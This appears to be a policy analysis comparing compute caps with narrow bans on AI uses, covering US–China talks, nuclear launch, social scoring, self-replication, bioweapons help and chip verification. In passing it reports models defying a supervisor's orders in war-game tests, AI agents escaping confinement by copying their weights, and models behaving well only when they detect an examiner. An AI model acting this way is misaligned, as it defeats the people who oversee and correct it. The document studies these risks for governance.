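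The commitment covers the least demanding step, since an on-site evaluator delays nothing until someone acts on the findings. Coordinating the pace would demand far more of companies, and one that slowed alone could fall behind quickly, since competitors often catch up within a month or two, according to Mint. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a reprinted commentary, asked whether the proposal was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. The suspicion is reasonable, because the companies that already own the best models would suffer least from a general slowdown. Invesco doubted that the companies were serious.

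Barnett recommends that governments act now to make a later cap possible, at what he considers a relatively small cost. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, limit exports of chip-making equipment, and fund research on telling training apart from ordinary use. These steps do not limit training, so they would prevent little harm by themselves. They matter because delay makes a cap more burdensome. Barnett judges, for example, that a state could reverse a decision to refuse inspections, but that the world could hardly undo algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model.

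### What the United States and China have accepted

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to any of this. NDTV reported that President Trump said of Amodei's proposal, "the only one that is happy about it is China". China's foreign ministry also criticized it, speaking of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation", according to VOA. Some American politicians disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called the same month for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

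After a summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for serious incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's wording, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

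Both governments can do all of this without delaying any model. Nothing announced would limit the size of a training run or require either side to declare its chips. The dialogue could still help prepare for a cap, since Barnett also recommends sharing information as a first step. But he means the locations of data centers and the abilities of unreleased models, which are much more sensitive than good practice in testing.

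The United States has restricted China's access to computing power for years by limiting sales of advanced AI chips, though it licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200. After Shenzhen, Bessent said restrictions would continue. Washington is evidently willing to let Nvidia lose some revenue to keep a rival behind. A mutual cap would have the opposite effect, because the leading country would give up its chance to extend its lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty, and Trump's remark about China suggests he had the same drawback in mind.

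If only strategic value mattered, China should have welcomed a proposal that would slow the leader in AI. Its ministry may have objected to the confrontation around the proposal more than to a slower pace. But it may also have doubted that American companies would stop, or wanted to keep its own chance of winning.

### How large the harm would have to be

Advocates of a cap reply that these costs must be weighed against the harm a cap could prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments impose strict safety rules on nuclear plants to guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task.

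*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites an estimate by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. A 10% chance of that is worth $60 trillion, over half of the world's yearly output. In the participation inequality, though, a government may count only its own people. Posner's figure comes to about $75,000 for each person alive today, while American regulators usually value a life at more than $10 million. The choice changes the answer for the United States:

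| Chance of extinction | Expected US loss at $75,000 a life | Expected US loss at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About $2.5 trillion | About $340 trillion |
| 0.1% | About $25 billion | About $3.4 trillion |

A cap that cost $90 billion a year would not be worth the money at the lowest of these figures, but almost any cap would be at the highest. The size of the AI industry isn't enough to determine whether a cap is worthwhile, because the probability and the value of a life each change the result by a factor of a hundred or more.

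These sums assume that the cap removes the whole risk, which critics doubt. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centers with 10,000 chips or more, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. Smuggled chips leave no sales record, and armies may refuse to let foreigners inspect their computers. If scattered clusters could train a model together over the internet, a developer could stay under the limit at every site and exceed it in total. Governments would also gain more from cheating as others obeyed, because a successful cheater would face no lawful competition.

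The advocates answer that a large secret program would be hard to staff and supply. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and other governments would notice if a country's best researchers disappeared from public view. They cite as precedent the nuclear treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than software that fits on a drive. Scher and colleagues themselves foresee that leaders may have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the treaty to compete with it.

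Critics also object to the power the treaty would create. The United States and China would each hold a veto over its technical body, and the treaty allows for devices that would let their council disable chips remotely. A university in Brazil would need both countries' permission for a training run that took more than a week on 16 chips. Researchers would have to answer officials' questions about their work. Enforcement would begin with sanctions, and Barnett accepts that in extreme cases states might have to use military force against a country that kept developing dangerous AI.

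Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence without a treaty would probably leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, if anyone controlled it at all. They suggest safeguards such as narrowly defined powers, shared control and openness. Their comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. A government that considers it decades away would have to accept the inspections and interviews now to prevent a tyranny that is still a guess.

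## What the narrow bans would prevent

Narrow bans would spare governments most of the cost of a compute cap, but they are worthwhile only if they also prevent much of the harm. Nobody can yet estimate how much they would prevent. Jackson and colleagues point out that most research on AI catastrophes describes how a disaster might unfold without estimating how likely it is, which makes it hard to compare dangers. Engineers calculating the risk of a reactor accident can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but they can't do the same for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of different tasks.

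A rougher method is to trace each danger from whoever would cause it to the damage, and ask what the ban changes at each step. The table gives short answers for four bans on the Global Call's list.

| Ban | Who would cause the harm | Does the ban bind them? | What would they do without it? | Does a breach show before the harm? | What would a compute cap add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI authority over nuclear launch | A nuclear-armed government | Yes, if it joins, though nobody can force it to comply | Probably keep a person in charge | Probably not | Almost nothing |
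| No social scoring | A government, or a firm that scores people | Yes, where it is law | Very little of it in Europe, more elsewhere | Usually not until a score hurts someone | Nothing |
| No unauthorized self-replication | A careless developer, or someone who sets a downloaded model loose | Only developers in member states | Try to prevent it, with mixed success | The ability shows in tests, but an escape may go unnoticed | Weaker future models, so less damage from an escape |
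| No help with biological weapons | A terrorist, a scientist or a secret state program | Not directly, since it binds the companies that supply the models | Leading companies already refuse to help, others may not | Yes for a public chatbot, no for a private model | Weaker future models, but no change to published ones |

### Nuclear launch

The ban covers only the order to launch, and military officers want AI in much of the rest of the system. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, US Air Force and Space Force officials expect AI to speed up decisions and help orders get through. They say that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, and that people will stay "in or at least on the loop". A person in the loop has to approve before anything happens. A person on the loop watches the machine and can stop it, but this gives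 little protection if they have two minutes and don't know why it raised the alarm. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found that states share no clear definition of either phrase, or of "human control".

The narrow bans would therefore leave most of the path to an accidental war open. NTI (2025), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported concerns among its scientific advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, lists several ways AI could cause escalation even with a person in charge. For example, the AI may work too fast for anyone to supervise, or a hidden error may spread through connected systems.

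The article proposes that states also agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states kept its yearly risk to a hypothetical one in 10,000, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years would still be about 4.4%. Such a limit would address the danger much better than a rule on who gives the order. But no government could show that it had met the limit, because nobody knows how to calculate the probability for a system that includes a large AI model.

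Experiments with language models give some idea of the risk from bad advice. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later test of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were games, and no army is known to let a chatbot launch missiles, so they provide little evidence about automated launch. They are better evidence that a president should be wary of a model's recommendations, which the ban lets him receive.

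The ban would probably have little effect on the launch order itself. In 2022 the United States became the first of the five officially recognized nuclear powers to commit to human control, and Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year, according to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Three of the five had therefore made the promise before China joined the United States in Lima. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, was not a party to the Lima statement, and a binding pledge from Russia would matter more than another from the United States.

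A compute cap would add almost nothing, because Soviet engineers built Perimeter with the computers of the 1980s.

### Social scoring

A ban on social scoring binds the people who would do the harm more directly than any other ban in the table. The offender is an identifiable ministry, city or company, and in a country with working courts a victim can sue it. Even so, the harm usually happens before a court steps in. A family that loses a benefit may not know that a score was the reason, and officials rarely publish their formulas. The Dutch fraud system SyRI was already in use when a court stopped it.

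How much a ban on social scoring prevents depends on where it applies. In Europe the practice hardly existed, so the ban mostly keeps it from starting, which could be useful if a later government wanted to adopt it. In an authoritarian state, the police and courts answer to the same government that wants the scores, so a domestic ban would protect people only as long as that government chose to obey it.

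No limit on computing power would protect people from being scored by their government. Rating 1.4 billion people on 100 weighted factors takes about 280 billion calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds. The draft treaty on superintelligence leaves training runs unregulated up to 10²² FLOP, about 36 billion times as many. A government might also use a language model to read everyone's messages and add what it found to the score, but existing models can already do that, and the draft treaty would let people keep using them.

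### Self-replication

For a model to escape, it or a helper has to copy its weights out of the developer's data center and run them on other machines. Copying a terabyte of weights over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, so the company would have roughly that long to notice. The company can gain time by limiting outgoing data. Once the copy is out, finding it is very hard, because a few chips anywhere can run it.

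The incidents of 2026 suggest that a ban on unauthorized copying could help, even though developers already want to prevent it. Leading companies failed to confine agents that they had strong reasons to confine, and a binding rule could make them and their competitors spend more on confinement. The rule would not bind a developer in a country that stayed out of the treaty, or a hobbyist who downloaded an open-weight model and told it to spread.

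A ban on models copying themselves makes an escape less likely, while a cap would keep future models weaker and so limit the damage one could do if it escaped. The ban treats a model that can barely pay for its own server the same as one that can break into a power grid, though the second could do far more damage. But a cap would come too late for the open-weight models that have already replicated in simple laboratory tests.

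### Help with biological weapons

The attacker is already breaking the law, so this ban targets his supplier, much as explosives rules make chemical companies check their customers.

This ban would probably change conduct most, because it would reach companies that have not copied the leading developers' voluntary safeguards. But most of the protection would come only when the last supplier complied, because an attacker refused by 19 of 20 equally capable chatbots can use the twentieth. Suppliers include anyone who has published the weights of a capable model, and a state with a secret weapons program would supply itself.

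Nobody knows how much harm the ban would prevent, even with full compliance, because the only laboratory trial of novices was inconclusive and tested models from mid-2025. The ban may prevent a great deal if today's models help experts much more than those models helped novices.

A compute cap would stop general-purpose models from becoming better advisers, but it would not weaken the ones already on people's hard drives, and it could miss specialized biology models, some of which are small. The draft treaty would also let its technical body approve larger runs for medicine, where much of the dangerous knowledge is useful.

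### What an inspector can see

All four answers depend partly on whether anyone would notice a breach. Arms control has mostly dealt with things that inspectors can measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried one warhead instead of three. As Fujimoto and Benz explain, experts developed a detector that could tell the two apart by their neutron emissions. Inspectors could therefore check a missile without taking it apart or learning how its warheads worked.

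Software in a nuclear command system gives off no comparable signal. An American inspector who wanted to verify that no program could launch China's missiles would have to read the code, confirm that it was the code actually running, and make sure that nobody changed it afterward. Neither China nor the United States would reveal that much about its command system. Even full access might not be enough if the system included a neural network, because researchers don't yet understand how these networks work well enough to agree on what one will do.

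Governments could still reduce suspicion by talking. Before the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, suggested that each side share its assessment of threatening new military systems and let the other correct it. This would take much less effort than an inspection, but a government that planned to cheat could take part just as easily as an honest one.

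Bans on uses are hard to enforce because lawful and unlawful uses can look identical from outside. The same face-recognition software, on the same servers, can find a lost child or a protester. Schwab and colleagues conclude that authorities can enforce these bans only after misconduct, and more than half of the prohibitions they studied don't specify who would detect it. A company that runs its own model can do better because it can read requests as they come in, but it can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

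A capability is easier to check, because examiners can test a finished model before anyone buys it. Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research already do this for the leading developers. Developers grant access voluntarily and inconsistently, and evaluators report getting days rather than weeks, according to Schwab and colleagues. Of the 136 provisions on testing they found in the twenty jurisdictions, only six are binding law, and only two provide for tests that measure uplift. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

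A model can't be tested before it is trained, and forecasts of its abilities are a poor substitute for tests. Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training runs because, they admit, nobody knows how large a run has to be to reach a particularly dangerous level. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, notes that skills that could give a country a decisive military advantage may appear as a by-product of general ability. A developer that promised that its model lacked these skills would therefore have to find and remove them.

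### Counting chips

Large training runs, by contrast, are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw around 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. They need a building and a power line, and few companies make chips this advanced. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the argument that governments should control chips much as they control uranium and plutonium. It cites 2023 work by the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thought AI treaties could be about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they focused on hardware and governments prepared the verification methods in time.

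Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what those methods might be. The owner of a data center would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors would have to confirm four things:

1. The declared models and their answers really came from the declared computation.
2. Those models pass whatever tests the agreement requires.
3. The declarations account for everything the known data centers did.
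4. Nobody has hidden a data center, or a large scattered collection of chips.

Inspectors could do much of this with electricity meters and spot checks. They would rerun random samples of the declared work on a small set of computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. The meters show roughly how hard the chips worked in total, so if the declared jobs add up to much less than that, the owner has hidden something. Governments could also build logging into the chips, attach devices that record the traffic between them, protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their own spies. Baker and colleagues count the meters and these five measures as six separate layers of verification.

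Combining layers makes cheating easier to detect. If each layer had a 60% chance of exposing a cheat and they were independent, three would expose him 94% of the time. But a cheat will target the weakest of the four checks, so excellent monitoring of known data centers won't expose a hidden one that intelligence agencies miss. The layers are also less independent than this calculation assumes, since a state able to silence its engineers can probably coach them for interviews too.

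Most of the hardware for these checks does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a working paper without formal peer review, assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start almost at once, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

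Baker and colleagues' methods cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They leave out smaller projects partly because inspectors would have to intrude on ordinary computers to find them. They add that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and that a leading model may not need wide deployment to be dangerous. A program that launches a missile and a scoring system used to bar a family from a school would both fall below the threshold, and so might a stolen chatbot run by a single attacker.

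Behavior-based bans fall in between. Inspectors can question a public chatbot, but that leaves out any model a company or government keeps private, and a dishonest company might recognize the examiner and make its model behave well for the test. To rule this out, inspectors would have to know which models the data centers were running, which would take much the same meters, taps and informants as a compute cap. Nobody has yet proposed paying for such checks, which is partly why behavior bans are cheap.

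### The capability remains

A ban on one use of an AI system leaves people with the system itself. Anyone the ban doesn't reach can still use it in the banned way, including governments that never signed, criminals, and people who downloaded the weights before the rules changed.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the companies covered by a ban account for 60% of a danger and that the ban removes nine-tenths of their share. It would then prevent 54% of the harm, and even perfect compliance would prevent only 60%. That might be well worth having, but the covered companies' share of the danger would shrink as others caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would reach their level in a couple of years.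 Roughly the same delays apply to safeguards. Two years after American and Chinese companies began refusing to help with a weapon, a company elsewhere might sell a model as capable as theirs were when the refusals began, but one that doesn't refuse.

Members can also leave a treaty. Officers who have kept a launch program switched off can switch it on in an afternoon, but a state that breaks a compute cap has to train a new model first. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips would need about eight weeks to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, and 10,000 would need a year and a half. Other governments would have that long to object if they noticed the chips being switched to training. The draft treaty lets large data centers keep operating, so this warning time may be shorter than its supporters would like.

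Governments could try to keep the dangerous software itself from spreading. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the closest precedent is a control on "intrusion software" that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of some 40 states, adopted in 2013. Security researchers objected that the wording would also restrict the tools and reports they exchanged to repair software, and members rewrote it in 2017. China does not belong to the group. A control on AI models that can hack would face the same two problems, and it would start after many such models were already public.

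A cap also leaves existing models in place, but it stops the supply of stronger ones. Under a use ban, each new generation of models gives more ability to people the ban doesn't reach.

### Where a use ban does better than a cap

Many harms don't require a powerful model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, took about 150,000 chip-hours to train, according to its makers. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of the draft treaty's threshold for prohibition. People have since adapted models of this kind to produce sexual images of children. Under a cap, a new generator of that size would need approval, but the existing one would remain, and only a law against making and sharing the images would apply to the people who use it. The EU's two new prohibitions do this.

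Narrow bans also address abuse by states. A police force can follow a dissident across a city with software far too small to fall under a treaty on superintelligence, and an army can fit a drone with a target-finding program that runs on a cheap chip. A compute cap might even make things worse if governments acted as though it had dealt with AI. A ban on the use specifies the abuse, which gives victims something to cite in court and opposition parties something to demand. It also covers software of any size, so it still applies when training becomes more efficient.

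The nuclear pledge also has this advantage, because it covers both a neural network and a simple program with ten rules. Governments can keep it without agreeing on what counts as AI.

In all these cases, the harmful actor is easy to identify and, at least in some countries, answers to courts or voters. Use bans work worst against people who are already hiding from the law. A use ban on self-replication would deter hardly anyone, because the harm may be caused by a model and fall on another country.

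### First step or substitute

Supporters of narrow bans often reply that a modest agreement leads to a stronger one, and their main recent evidence is the Lima sentence. Before the Beijing summit, CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, noted that the sentence had taken a year of "grinding diplomacy" and argued that Trump had an opportunity to go much further. The Chatham House article made a similar case. In the copy reposted by CNDP India, it also says the statement may have mattered most because it showed that major powers could agree on the subject at all. According to Bessent, the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 then went beyond nuclear weapons.

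The Council on Foreign Relations paper *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the nuclear statement is probably not a model for anything else. It calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. Safety agreements that slowed China's AI development would be far harder to get. The speaker on ChinaTalk would not call the Lima sentence an agreement, though he counted getting the same words into both governments' accounts of a meeting as a win.

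Events in November fit the doubters' view somewhat better. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Washington thus reached an understanding on military use while restricting only its rival's compute. There is no sign that the understanding made a mutual limit more likely.

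Older arms control offers evidence for both sides. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international body control everything to do with atomic energy, from raw materials to power plants, and the Soviet Union refused. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) describes the less ambitious bargain President Eisenhower offered in 1953, in which states would share peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to seek the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded within four years, and inspections and the non-proliferation treaty grew from that bargain. Chesterman would like a similar agency for AI, to enforce red lines and spread the benefits.

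But Eisenhower's bargain was easier to accept because it gave states nuclear capability. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The regime became stronger only after this breach frightened the supplier countries into forming a group to tighten export controls.

The ban on poison gas took even longer. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons, so states could still make and store them. Italy, a party to the protocol, used gas in Ethiopia ten years later. States did not outlaw biological weapons themselves until 1972, 47 years after the protocol, or chemical weapons until 1993, 68 years after it. Supporters can fairly say that the protocol established a norm on which the later treaties built.

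A partial ban can also reduce public pressure for a full one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The public had mainly objected to fallout, and the protests declined once fallout did. Both superpowers carried out most of their tests after 1963, underground. A treaty against all tests followed in 1996 but is still not in force. The Global Call's supporters run a similar risk, because a government that has signed a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons can tell voters that it has acted on AI.

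The ozone treaties are the best counterexample. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol set them two years later. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the convention, and the chemical industry was close to having substitutes. When the evidence arrived, governments used an institution they had already built.

Time matters more for AI than it did in most of these cases. Training keeps getting more efficient, which makes any compute cap less effective over time, and Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI as one of the other changes that would make later restraint difficult. A sequence that takes decades, like those for gas and nuclear tests, would end long after a compute cap had stopped being practical.

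Whether a narrow ban helps therefore depends a good deal on what governments build to enforce it. The Lima sentence created no inspectors, tests or declarations, so it could contribute only a habit of talking to a broader agreement. A ban on AI help with biological weapons that required independent tests before release would create trained examiners, agreed thresholds and a right of access to unreleased models. Barnett argues that steering or slowing AI takes largely the same machinery as halting it, and Scher and colleagues set out a staged plan that leads from present conditions to their treaty. A government that had let inspectors into a data center to check a filter could ask them to check a training run as well.

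Inspections set up for a narrow ban could later help enforce a cap, and opponents of a cap can see this. A state that would never accept limits on training has good reason to refuse inspectors even for a ban it likes, or to prefer a ban that doesn't need them. The narrow bans most likely to lead to something stronger may therefore be the hardest to agree on.
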